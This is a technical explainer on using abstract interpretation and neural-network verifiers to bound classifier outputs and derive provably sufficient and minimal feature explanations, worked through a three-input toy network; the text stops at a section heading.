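# Explaining Neural Network Classifications with Abstract Interpretation

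## What abstract interpretation is and how it bounds a network's output

Abstract interpretation computes guaranteed bounds on a program's results for a whole set of inputs at once, without running the program on each one. Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the theory in *Abstract Interpretation* (1977). They developed it for ordinary software, and it is still used mostly in compilers and code-checking tools. Around 2018, researchers began applying it to neural networks, first to check that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer, and later to explain the answer.

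Explaining a classification starts with asking which features of the input it depends on. A feature is one input variable, such as the brightness of one pixel or one column of a table. Suppose a network labels an image of a handwritten digit as a 7, and a proof shows that the label stays 7 however the corner pixels vary within a stated range. Then the label does not depend on the corners within that range, and the remaining pixels, held at their original values, are enough to guarantee it. Researchers call a set of features that guarantees the label in this way a sufficient explanation. Gradient and Shapley-value methods give each feature a score but do not provide this kind of proof.

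Proving that no change flips the label is hard because even a handful of pixels can take far too many combinations of values to try. Testing can disprove the claim by finding a change that flips the label, but it can't prove the claim while any combination remains untested. Abstract interpretation avoids this problem by running the network on the whole set of altered inputs at once, though its answer is sometimes too cautious.

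The Cousots used "interpretation" in the programmer's sense, in which an interpreter is a program that executes other programs. An abstract interpreter executes them on abstract values, each of which stands for a set of numbers. This differs from "interpretability" in AI, which usually means making a model understandable to people. Abstract interpretation does not itself make a network easier to understand, so the explanations come later, from what people can prove with the bounds.

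### Running a program on sets of values

Two lines of code are enough to show both how the method works and what goes wrong with it:

```
y = x
z = x - y
```

Whatever x is, z is 0. Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 1, so the analysis runs the program on the interval [0, 1]. The first line copies x, so the analysis gives y the range [0, 1], which is exact. For the second line, it finds the range of x − y when x and y can be any two numbers in [0, 1]. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, so the analysis returns [−1, 1] for z.

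That answer is correct, since 0 lies between −1 and 1, but it is much wider than necessary. The loss comes from combining the two lines, not from either line alone. Interval subtraction gives the exact range for two unrelated numbers, but separate intervals for y and x don't record that they are the same number. Nearly everything below is about this kind of loss and what it takes to avoid it.

Abstract interpretation replaces each set of values with a simple shape that encloses it. A family of such shapes is called an abstract domain, and intervals are the simplest useful one. Each operation f in the program then needs a counterpart F that works on shapes. If γ(a) is the set of values inside the shape a, then F is sound when, for every shape a, f sends each value in γ(a) to a value in γ(F(a)). F may therefore return a shape that is too big, but never one that leaves out a possible result.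 If F is sound for f and G is sound for g, then applying F followed by G is sound for applying f followed by g. A designer can therefore guarantee soundness for the whole program by checking each operation separately.

Analyzing loops in an ordinary program requires extra techniques, because the analysis has to find a shape that stops growing from one iteration to the next. A feed-forward network has no loops, so the analysis finishes after one pass through the layers.

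An analysis as a whole is sound if every property it reports as proved actually holds. Interval analysis is sound, but it can fail to prove properties that are true. For example, it cannot prove that z never exceeds 0.5 in the program above, even though this is true. An analysis is complete if it always either proves the property or produces a counterexample, meaning a concrete input that violates it. Interval analysis is not complete, and neither is any other method that makes a single fast pass with approximate shapes.

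### Classifiers, margins and perturbation regions

A neural network classifier takes a list of d features and returns k numbers, called logits, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The networks in this literature mostly alternate between affine layers, which compute weighted sums and add constants, and layers that apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each sum. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Urban (2020), in *Static Analysis of Neural Networks*, writes a small network of this kind as about a dozen Python-style assignments, with lines that compute a weighted sum followed by lines that replace the sum with 0 if it is negative. Written this way, a network is an unusually simple program, and the Cousots' theory applies to it directly.

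The perturbation region is the set of inputs to analyse. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses the common choice, which is every input whose features each differ from the original by at most a radius ε. A restricted region is more useful for explanations. It lets some features vary by up to ε and fixes all the others at their original values.

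The margin is the predicted class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The prediction holds as long as the margin is positive. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the margin is positive for every input in a region. It returns "proved" if it finds a lower bound on the margin over the region that is above zero, and "refuted" if it finds a counterexample, an input in the region that the network assigns to a different class. Otherwise, the query stays undecided.

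Most of the domains below lose little or no precision on the weighted sums in affine layers, provided they track how quantities depend on one another. The loss comes mainly from ReLU's kink at zero. If a unit's incoming sum z is positive over the whole region, ReLU leaves z unchanged and the unit is linear. If z is always negative, the unit is constantly 0. The analysis has to approximate only when z can take both signs, and verification papers call such a unit unstable.

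### A toy network

The following network has three inputs and two classes, A and B, and is small enough to check by hand:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
h3 = ReLU(x3)

score of A = 2.6
score of B = h1 + h2 + h3
```

The input to explain has x1 = x2 = x3 = 0, and a free feature may take any value in [−1, 1], so ε is 1. At the original input B scores 0, and the network predicts A with a margin of 2.6. Because A's score is constant, the prediction holds over a region exactly when the highest score that B can reach there is below 2.6. (In a realistic network both scores vary. Verifiers then usually bound the difference between them directly, since two separate bounds would throw away whatever the scores have in common.)

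When x1 and x2 are free and x3 is fixed at 0, the true maximum of B is 2, so the prediction A is safe. If both sums are positive, B equals (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, B equals that sum, which also can't exceed 2. Each method can be judged by how close its bound on B comes to 2.

### Intervals

Interval propagation passes a lower and an upper limit through every operation. For a weighted sum, it takes the worst case of each term separately, so the sum's upper limit uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. For ReLU, it applies the function to both limits, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This takes little computation because each operation needs only two numbers for each quantity.

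With x1 and x2 free, the sum x1 + x2 lies in [−2, 2], and so does x1 − x2. After ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2]. Adding them gives B a range of [0, 4]. Since the upper bound of 4 is above 2.6, the analysis is inconclusive.

The limits of 2 on h1 and h2 are each correct, but h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1. Adding the limits treats x2 as if it could be 1 and −1 at once, which is the same mistake as in the two-line program. A smaller version of this error occurs when x2 and x3 are free and x1 is fixed. Then h1 is ReLU(x2) and h2 is ReLU(−x2), so at most one of them is above zero. Intervals still allow 1 for each, plus 1 for h3, which gives a bound of 3 when the true maximum is 2.

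### Linear bounds

Linear-bound methods remedy this by keeping formulas as well as numbers. They bound every unit above and below by linear functions of the previous layer. Zhang, Weng, Chen and colleagues presented CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and Singh, Gehr, Püschel and colleagues presented DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). The two methods are similar enough that De Palma and colleagues write them as a single option, "CROWN / DeepPoly". Methods of this kind are known as LiRPA, short for linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis.

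Affine layers are already linear, so all the work is in ReLU. Take a unit whose incoming sum z ranges from l to u with l < 0 < u. ReLU is a convex function, so between any two points on its graph it lies on or below the straight line joining them. The graph's endpoints over this range are (l, 0) and (u, u). The line through them has slope u/(u − l) and is zero at z = l, which gives the upper bound

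ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This line is the chord. Both 0 and z are valid lower bounds on ReLU(z). Urban's slides on DeepPoly use 0 when u ≤ −l, that is, when the range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and z otherwise.

Back to the toy network with x1 and x2 free. Both sums range over [−2, 2], so both chords are 2(z + 2)/4, or z/2 + 1. Then

B = h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

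The x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals, and the bound drops from 4 to 3, still above 2.6. The slopes of the two lines preserve the link between h1 and h2, but each constant term of 1 comes from one unit's range of [−2, 2] alone. The two sums add up to 2·x1, so they cannot both be near 2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 both sums equal 1, where the chord is at 1.5 and the true ReLU at 1. These two errors of 0.5 account for the whole gap between the bound of 3 and the true maximum of 2.

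A method that relaxes the units one at a time over these ranges cannot prove an upper bound on B below 3, whichever lines it uses. The chord is already the lowest straight line that stays above ReLU over [−2, 2]. The refinement α-CROWN adjusts the lower lines by gradient ascent, but this does not help because both units enter B with positive weights, so the upper bound uses only the upper lines.

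With x2 and x3 free, linear bounds can prove A where intervals could not. The sums are now x2 and −x2, each in [−1, 1], with chords (x2 + 1)/2 and (−x2 + 1)/2. The chords add up to 1 for every value of x2. The third unit adds at most 1, so B is at most 2, which is enough for the analysis to prove A.

An example with a single hidden layer doesn't show what happens to the formulas in deeper networks, which is an important part of the method. Urban works through an example with two inputs, each in [0, 1], whose sum s runs from 0 to 2. The first two hidden layers contain four units whose incoming sums are always positive, so their ReLUs have no effect. The next layer computes two quantities that simplify to 3s + 2 and s − 1. Their true ranges are [2, 8] and [−1, 1], but interval propagation returns [0, 10] and [−4, 4]. If these were the two class scores, keeping the formulas would prove that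 the first class always wins. Interval propagation would not, because its two ranges overlap.

Urban then adds another layer. The second quantity passes through a ReLU, giving r = ReLU(s − 1), and the network's scores become 1.5s + 2 − 2r for the first class and r for the second. This ReLU is unstable. A simple symbolic method keeps formulas until it reaches an unstable unit, then replaces that unit's output with a new unknown, here between 0 and 1. It bounds the first score by [0, 5] and the second by [0, 1]. These ranges overlap, so the method can't prove which class scores higher. DeepPoly uses the chord, which here gives r ≤ s/2. Because the first score subtracts 2r, this upper bound on r gives a lower bound on the score of 1.5s + 2 − s = 0.5s + 2, which is at least 2. The second score is at most 1, so DeepPoly proves that the first class always scores higher.

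The general procedure, back-substitution, starts from the quantity of interest at the output and replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient. It repeats this layer by layer until only input features remain. The result is a linear function of the features, with a separate coefficient for each one. The procedure then takes the worst case of this function over the perturbation region.

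### Zonotopes

Zonotopes also track how quantities depend on each other. They represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the two-line program, x and y both become 0.5 + 0.5e, with the same symbol e, so x − y is exactly 0. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot described a zonotope domain for program analysis in *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+* (2009). Gehr, Mirman, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues are usually credited with first applying this kind of analysis to neural networks, with their analyser *AI2* (2018).

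Weighted sums of zonotopes are exact. At an unstable ReLU the analysis encloses the graph in a band between two parallel lines, with the chord on top, and introduces a new symbol to cover the height of the band. For the toy network with x1 and x2 free, this gives

h1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2 and h2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2,

where e1 and e2 stand for the two inputs and e3 and e4 for the two new errors. B is then e1 + 1 + (e3 + e4)/2, with a range of [−1, 3]. The upper end agrees with the linear bound because both methods use the chord. The lower end is worse, since B can never be negative and DeepPoly's lower lines would say so. Parallel lines are the price of keeping the shape a zonotope.

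### What each method can prove

The values below are the highest scores of B under each method for each choice of freed features. A bound below 2.6 proves that the prediction is A.

| Freed features | Exact | Linear bounds | Intervals | Does A really hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| {3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 3 | 3 | no |
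| {2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 4 | 5 | no |

Because both methods are sound, no number in the linear or interval columns is below the exact one. Both methods can prove that any single feature is safe to free. Freeing the pair {2, 3} is also safe, which linear bounds can prove but intervals cannot. Freeing {1, 2} is safe too, but neither method can prove it.

The linear bound is 3 for both {1, 2} and {1, 3}, but only one of these rows has a real counterexample. Setting x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 gives h1 = h2 = h3 = 1, so B scores 3 and the prediction flips. A bound on the wrong side of the threshold therefore does not show that a counterexample exists. A verifier has to search for one separately, usually with a gradient-guided method like those used to attack networks, and it can check any candidate by running the network on it.

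These failures make explanations larger than the network's behaviour requires, because more features stay fixed each time the analysis cannot free a set of them.

### Branch and bound

If a region is too hard to handle in one pass, a verifier can split it into cases and handle each separately, a method called branch and bound. De Palma and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which the verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases. For each case, it searches for a counterexample and, if it finds one, stops and reports the property as refuted. Otherwise it computes a bound. If the bound proves the property for that case, the verifier removes the case from the list. If not, it replaces the case with two smaller ones. When the list is empty, the property holds throughout the region.

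For ReLU networks, the natural way to split into cases is by the sign of one unstable unit's incoming sum. The unit outputs the sum unchanged when it is positive and zero when it is negative, so neither case still needs a chord for that unit. On the toy network with {1, 2} free, the calculation takes three cases.

The first split is on the sign of x1 + x2. If it is negative, h1 is 0 and B is just h2, which is at most 2, so B is below 2.6 and this case is proved. If x1 + x2 is positive or zero, h1 is exactly x1 + x2, while h2 is still bounded by its chord. The bound on B becomes x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, or 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. That is above 2.6, so this case needs another split, on the sign of x1 − x2. If it is negative, h2 is 0 and B is x1 + x2, which is at most 2. If it is positive or zero, B is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is also at most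 2. These three cases cover the whole region, so they prove that B stays below 2.6, which one linear pass could not do.

The bounding method still matters after the split. Plain intervals fail in the last case, where they let h1 and h2 each reach 2 and give a bound of 4 again, because the ReLU didn't cause the loose bound there. They could succeed if the verifier split the input instead. When the range of x2 is split into four slices of width 0.5, the interval bound in each slice is 2.5, and all four pass. Splitting inputs works well with two features but badly with thousands, which is why De Palma and colleagues split on ReLUs for high-dimensional inputs.

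Given enough time, splitting on ReLUs makes a verifier complete. Once every unstable unit has a fixed sign, the network is linear on what remains of the region, and standard optimisation can find its exact maximum there. The bound is exact only if it respects the constraints that define each case, which modern verifiers build into the propagation. Each split can double the number of cases, so n unstable units may require up to 2ⁿ cases. The underlying problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

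Practical verifiers have a timeout and return "undecided" when it expires, so even a theoretically complete verifier becomes incomplete. It remains sound, because the timeout does not invalidate anything it has proved. De Palma and colleagues criticize much of the earlier literature on explanations because its definitions assume that the verifier always reaches an answer, which it often does not on large networks.

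### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best recent evidence comes from an annual competition that runs the field's tools on the same problems and hardware. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 queries, each with a network, a region, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 queries, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Zonotopes remain competitive, as PyRAT, which relies on them, came third, and CORA came sixth.

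One entry, SuperSimple, is a useful comparison because it doesn't use branch and bound. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison is a little unfair to plain linear bounds, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, has results on only 17 of the track's 24 benchmarks, and faced some benchmarks whose designers had removed the queries that CROWN could prove unaided. Still, branch and bound mostly adds proofs, which explanations need.

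The collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu gives a cleaner comparison. Its networks issue turn advice to aircraft and have only five inputs and 300 hidden units. In the original work on these 186 queries, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. SuperSimple, which uses bounds alone, proved only 54 of the 139, even though the networks are very small. These queries are harder in one respect than a small perturbation of one image, because they cover large parts of the input space.

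Verifiers can now handle image classifiers with a few million parameters, though not for every image. The benchmark cifar100 uses two networks of 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and 200 small colour images, excluding those that CROWN can prove alone. In 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved that the prediction stays constant for 127 images and refuted this for 33, leaving a fifth undecided. The vision transformers in the competition are much smaller, with around 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. The designers kept them shallow because the attention mechanism contains several kinds of nonlinear operation that are harder to bound than ReLU.

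The gaps remain even with more time. Ladner and colleagues also describe six image classifiers trained to make verification easier. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries overall and on 14.33 per cent of those for the worst network. Timeouts at this rate are a serious problem because one explanation can require hundreds or thousands of queries.

The difficulty of a query depends mostly on how many units become unstable, which depends on how many features are free and how far they may move. Parameter count alone is a poor guide. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but its queries range from altering a single pixel to altering all 150,528 input values, which are very different problems. Another benchmark has networks of up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of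 their weights are zero.

A sound method can still be implemented incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results, or missing counterexamples, for eight of the thirteen tools. The winner had one. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it mostly by prompting an AI coding assistant over two months. The theory also treats numbers as exact, while real networks round them to finite precision, so an input very close to a decision boundary can change class from one machine to another. The organisers now accept a counterexample as grounds for penalising another tool's proof only if it holds without any numerical tolerance in a fixed reference environment.

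Language models are mostly beyond strict verification. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope construction to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and checks whether small perturbations can change its top prediction for the next token. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. These certificates are weaker than the proofs above because the method depends on a safety multiplier whose value comes from testing. At a multiplier of 1.5, the rate was 54 per cent, but sampling showed that some of the certificates were false. At 2.0, sampling found no false certificates, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they are all correct.

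## Explanations as sets of sufficient features

Each "yes" in the toy network's table also means that the fixed features are enough to determine the prediction within the region where the others vary. For example, when x1 is 0, the prediction remains A however features 2 and 3 vary in [−1, 1], so {1} is a sufficient explanation.

### The definition

The idea first appeared for classifiers with discrete features, in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018). A partial input keeps the values of some features and leaves the others blank. It explains the decision if every way of filling in the blanks gives the same class and no smaller part of it has this property. The paper calls such a partial input a PI-explanation, after the prime implicants of Boolean logic. A prime implicant is a set of conditions that together guarantee that a formula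 is true, where no condition can be removed without losing that guarantee.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, extended this to any model that an automated solver can take as a set of constraints, including neural networks with real-valued inputs. They treat explanation as abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. The observation is the predicted class E, a formula F encodes the network, and the available hypotheses are the statements "feature 1 has value x1", "feature 2 has value x2" and so on. An explanation is a subset C of those statements that, together with F, logically implies E. In terms of features, a set X is sufficient for the prediction at x if

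for every input x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in X, the class of x′ is the class of x.

The same sets go by several names. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) traces both "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation" back to the PI-explanations of Shih and colleagues. These names usually imply that the set would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, and many authors add the word "weak" when it might contain unnecessary features.

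Both definitions let the features outside X take any value, which is a demanding requirement for a neural network. In the toy network, a large enough change to any one feature flips the prediction (for example, x3 = 3), so with no limit on the inputs the only sufficient set is {1, 2, 3}. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, encountered this problem with networks that classify film reviews. Their features are words, which the network receives as lists of numbers called embeddings, and they let each free word move only within a bounded set around its embedding. The smallest explanation can still be the whole review, as it was for "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" even at a radius of 0.1.

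Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, gave the general version with a radius. A set X is sufficient at x within ε if

for every input x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in X and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the class of x′ is the class of x.

If the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is the largest change to any single feature, the inputs in this definition are exactly those in the restricted region from the previous section. With the added condition, the definition makes no claim about distant inputs, but ordinary robustness verifiers can check whether a set of features is sufficient, as *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) points out. This mattered in practice because, according to Huang and Marques-Silva, earlier methods had only handled networks with a few tens of ReLU units. From here on, "sufficient" means sufficient within a stated region.

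### Minimal and minimum explanations

The set of all features is always sufficient because it leaves no feature free to vary, but it is useless as an explanation. The interesting sets are small, in one of two senses. A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient explanation has fewer features.

Fixing an extra feature only shrinks the region, so any set that contains a sufficient explanation is also sufficient. Minimality can therefore be defined one feature at a time, because if no single feature can be removed without losing sufficiency, no group can be either.

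According to the exact column of the toy network's table, the sets {1} and {3} are sufficient for radius 1. The set {2} is not, because setting x1 = x3 = 1 flips the prediction while x2 stays at 0, and the empty set fails for the same reason. Every pair of features is sufficient but contains {1} or {3}, so no pair is minimal. The minimal explanations are therefore {1} and {3}, and both are also minimum because they have the same size.

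An example from Shih and colleagues separates the two ideas. Their classifier decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. It admits an applicant who has all four, and this decision has three minimal explanations:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam
- a first application, a passed exam and good grades

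Only the pair is minimum. The second set is still minimal, because all three of its features are needed to guarantee admission when grades can be bad. For example, with work experience and a first application but a failed exam and bad grades, the probability of admission falls to 0.26, below the threshold of 0.5. A method that arrives at this set can't reach the smaller one just by dropping features, because it would have to remove two and restore one it had already dropped.

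The word "optimal" has different meanings in different papers. La Malfa and colleagues use it for an explanation with the lowest total cost, which is a minimum explanation when every word has the same cost. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses it for an explanation that is minimal but not necessarily minimum.

### Why irrelevance is a property of sets

Testing features separately doesn't justify freeing several at once, because features that are irrelevant one by one can be critical jointly. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) state this as a proposition in *FAME*. On the toy network, each of the three features can vary alone without changing the prediction, so separate tests would discard all three, even though varying features 1 and 3 together can flip the prediction.

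Whether feature 1 is irrelevant depends on which other features are free to vary. It is irrelevant when feature 3 stays fixed, but not when feature 3 varies. So feature 1's absence from the explanation {3} doesn't mean that the network ignores it.

### From bounds to an explanation

Suppose an analysis has bounded the network's output when the features in a set A are free to vary. The argument from this bound to an explanation has three premises.

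1. The region contains every input whose features in A differ from the original by at most ε and whose other features keep their original values.
2. The analysis is sound, so the number L it returns is no greater than the margin at any input in this region.
3. L is above zero.

The margin is therefore positive at every input in the region, so no change to the features in A can alter the class. By definition, the features outside A are a sufficient explanation. On the toy network with features 2 and 3 free, linear bounds give B a score of at most 2, so L is 2.6 − 2 = 0.6, which proves that {1} is sufficient.

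The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt a premise. The first premise is a choice about which inputs to cover, and the third can be checked by looking at a number. The second is the most likely to fail in practice, because it depends on correct code and careful rounding as well as on the theory.

A set of features can be safe to free even when the bound is inconclusive. In the toy network's table, freeing {1, 2} and freeing {1, 3} give the same inconclusive bound, but only one of these pairs is safe to free.

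De Palma and colleagues give the example of a breast-cancer classifier with nine features. A basic algorithm tries to free each feature in turn and keeps those it can't free, which leaves features 6, 7 and 9. The verifier found a counterexample only for feature 6. It ran out of time on the other two, so a reader can't conclude that they affect the prediction. De Palma and colleagues therefore label such features "unknown" to separate them from the rest.

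A counterexample for each kept feature removes this doubt. Wu and colleagues collect these without extra computation, because the verifier produces one when it shows that a feature cannot be freed. Each counterexample changes only that feature and others that are already free. Later steps only add to the free features, so all the counterexamples are still valid at the end, and together they prove that the explanation is minimal. They do not prove that each feature is needed in every explanation. In the toy network, a counterexample justifies keeping feature 1 after features 2 and 3 are free, yet {3} is a sufficient set without it.

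### Abstract explanations

Boumazouza and colleagues define an abstract explanation as a set of features for which the bounds from the abstract analysis prove that the margin stays positive when those features are fixed. Every abstract explanation is sufficient, by the argument above, but the analysis is too loose to prove that some other sets are sufficient, so those sets don't count as abstract explanations.

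An abstract explanation is minimal when the same analysis can no longer prove the prediction without any one of its features. Minimality in this sense depends on the abstract domain, as the toy network shows at radius 1:

| Method of proof | Minimal explanations it can establish |
|---|---|
| Exact | {1}, {3} |
| Linear bounds | {1}, {2, 3} |
| Intervals | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |

With linear bounds, {2, 3} is minimal, although feature 2 contributes nothing and {3} would be sufficient. Linear bounds can't prove that {3} is sufficient, because the proof requires freeing features 1 and 2 together, and the linear bound on B is then 3. Intervals do worse and need two features in every case. They return {1, 3} as minimal, although either feature alone would be enough.

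These explanations are all correct, but some include more features than necessary. "Minimal" in a paper that uses abstract domains can therefore mean only that the analysis used could not remove any more features, as Boumazouza and colleagues acknowledge. They pass their result to a slower, exact verifier to get a truly minimal explanation.

### Duality with counterexamples

Huang and Marques-Silva use the term contrastive explanation for a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when they vary within the radius and all others stay fixed. The toy network has exactly one at radius 1, {1, 3}.

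Sufficient sets and contrastive explanations determine each other. A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If a set X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y, then fixing X leaves all of Y free to change in a way that flips the class, so X is not sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, then some counterexample changes only features outside X, and those features include a contrastive explanation that has no feature in common with X.

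The minimal explanations are therefore the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, called minimal hitting sets. Conversely, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal explanations. On the toy network, the minimal hitting sets of {1, 3} are {1} and {3}, which are its minimal explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva prove the result for any radius and trace the version without a radius to earlier research on fault diagnosis.

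The admissions example is a better test because it has more structure. Turning any single feature of the successful applicant negative leaves the decision unchanged. Turning two features negative leads to rejection for five of the six possible pairs. The exception is the first application and the exam, where the probability of admission is still 0.91. The five pairs that lead to rejection are the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sets that share at least one feature with each of them are exactly the three explanations listed earlier.

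If changing one feature alone can flip the class, that feature belongs to every sufficient explanation. If a feature appears in no minimal explanation, it appears in no contrastive one either, so freeing it makes no difference anywhere in the region. At radius 1, feature 2 of the toy network is irrelevant in this strong sense, but features 1 and 3 are not.

Ignatiev and colleagues use the duality to find minimum explanations. Their algorithm keeps a list of the feature sets that counterexamples have changed. In each round, it picks the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every set on the list, then uses the solver to check whether that candidate is sufficient. The algorithm stops if it is, and otherwise adds the set of features changed by the solver's counterexample to the list. The list starts empty, so the first candidate is the empty set. On the toy network, the solver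 might return the counterexample x1 = x3 = 1, which adds {1, 3} to the list. The next candidate could be {1}, which is sufficient, so the search ends after two queries. The result must be minimum because every sufficient explanation has to contain a feature from each set on the list, and the algorithm picked the smallest set that does.

A counterexample that changes more features than necessary slows the algorithm down. If the solver had returned x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 and x3 = 1, the list would contain {1, 2, 3}, and the algorithm might have wasted a round on {2}. La Malfa and colleagues found that convergence was often difficult for their text networks, particularly with large regions. They added a search for counterexamples that change only a few words, which puts smaller sets in the list and also reduces the number of solver calls.

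### The cost of finding explanations

Finding a minimal explanation takes much less computation than finding a minimum one. Ignatiev and colleagues find a minimal explanation with one solver call per feature, so an image with 784 pixels takes 784 calls. For a minimum explanation, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case.

Better algorithms are unlikely to close this gap. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) showed that, for ReLU networks, checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete. Roughly, a counterexample is a short proof that a set is insufficient, but no short proof of sufficiency is known in general. They also showed that, for the same networks, deciding whether any sufficient set has at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and researchers believe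 this class is strictly harder. This second problem combines a search over sets of features with a search, for each set, over all possible values of the remaining features, so the search over sets would remain even if a verifier could check each set instantly.

Other models pose the same difficulty. For a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees, Barceló and colleagues show that checking a set is easy but the minimum version of the problem is still NP-complete. Of the models they consider, both problems are easy only for networks with no hidden layers. Their proofs assume that every feature is 0 or 1 and that free features can take either value, so they don't directly settle how hard the problems are within a radius ε. For that case, *Logic-Based Explainability* gives the practical rule that computing an explanation is about as hard as verifying robustness, apart from a factor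 for the number of features. This is why nearly all work on larger networks aims for minimal explanations or abstract ones.

### The choice of radius

A sceptic could object that these explanations depend as much on ε as on the network. The toy network bears this out. B's highest score grows in proportion to the radius, so one can work out the minimal explanations for every radius by hand:

| Radius ε | Minimal explanations |
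|---|---|
| below about 0.87 | the empty set |
| from about 0.87 to just below 1.3 | {1}, {3} |
| from 1.3 to just below 2.6 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| 2.6 and above | {1, 2, 3} |

At a radius of 0.8, no change within the region can flip the prediction, so there is nothing to explain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this case and recommend a larger radius. At 1.5, feature 2 appears in an explanation, although it was irrelevant at radius 1. Huang and Marques-Silva give a two-feature example in which the explanation also depends on the radius. At radius 0.5, the class flips only if both features change, so fixing either one is enough, but at radius 1, changing either one alone flips the class, so both have to stay fixed.

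The radius is part of any claim that a set of features is sufficient. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, makes the point geometrically. Once a radius is given, an explanation describes a region of input space and depends on more than the choice of features. There is therefore no contradiction in {1} being sufficient within radius 1 but not within radius 1.5. A sufficient set stays sufficient at smaller radii, since a smaller region contains no new inputs, but a minimal set may not stay minimal. When the radius shrinks from 1.5 to 1, {1, 2} is still sufficient, but feature 2 is no longer needed.

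This defends the truth of an explanation but doesn't help anyone choose ε, and I don't think the literature has a good general answer.

Researchers often take the radius ε from earlier work. Boumazouza and colleagues use 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs so that their results are comparable with those of an earlier tool. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it gives users no reason to care about changes of that particular size. The radius is easier to choose when it has a physical meaning, such as the known error of a sensor.

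### Many explanations for one prediction

Shih and colleagues also explain a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 minimal explanations, the two shortest with nine votes each. A tool that returns a single explanation would show one of the 30, and which one might depend only on the order in which the tool tried the votes.

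All 30 explanations are true, so showing one of them is incomplete but not wrong. The duality also makes it possible to enumerate them or to report the features they all share. But few people would read 30 lists of nine or more votes, and the explanations may have no features in common. The three explanations of the admissions decision share none, and neither do {1} and {3}.

Which explanation is selected matters most when someone has an interest in the answer. La Malfa and colleagues count a decision as biased if changing only protected words, such as a director's name in a film review, can flip it. They prove that this happens exactly when no sufficient explanation leaves out all the protected words. A single explanation without the director's name therefore proves that changing the name alone can't flip the decision within the region. But the name may still matter in combination with other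 words. The owner of the toy network could publish {3} to suggest that feature 1 plays no part, and the guarantee would be correct even though changing features 1 and 3 together can flip the prediction.

### Unrealistic inputs

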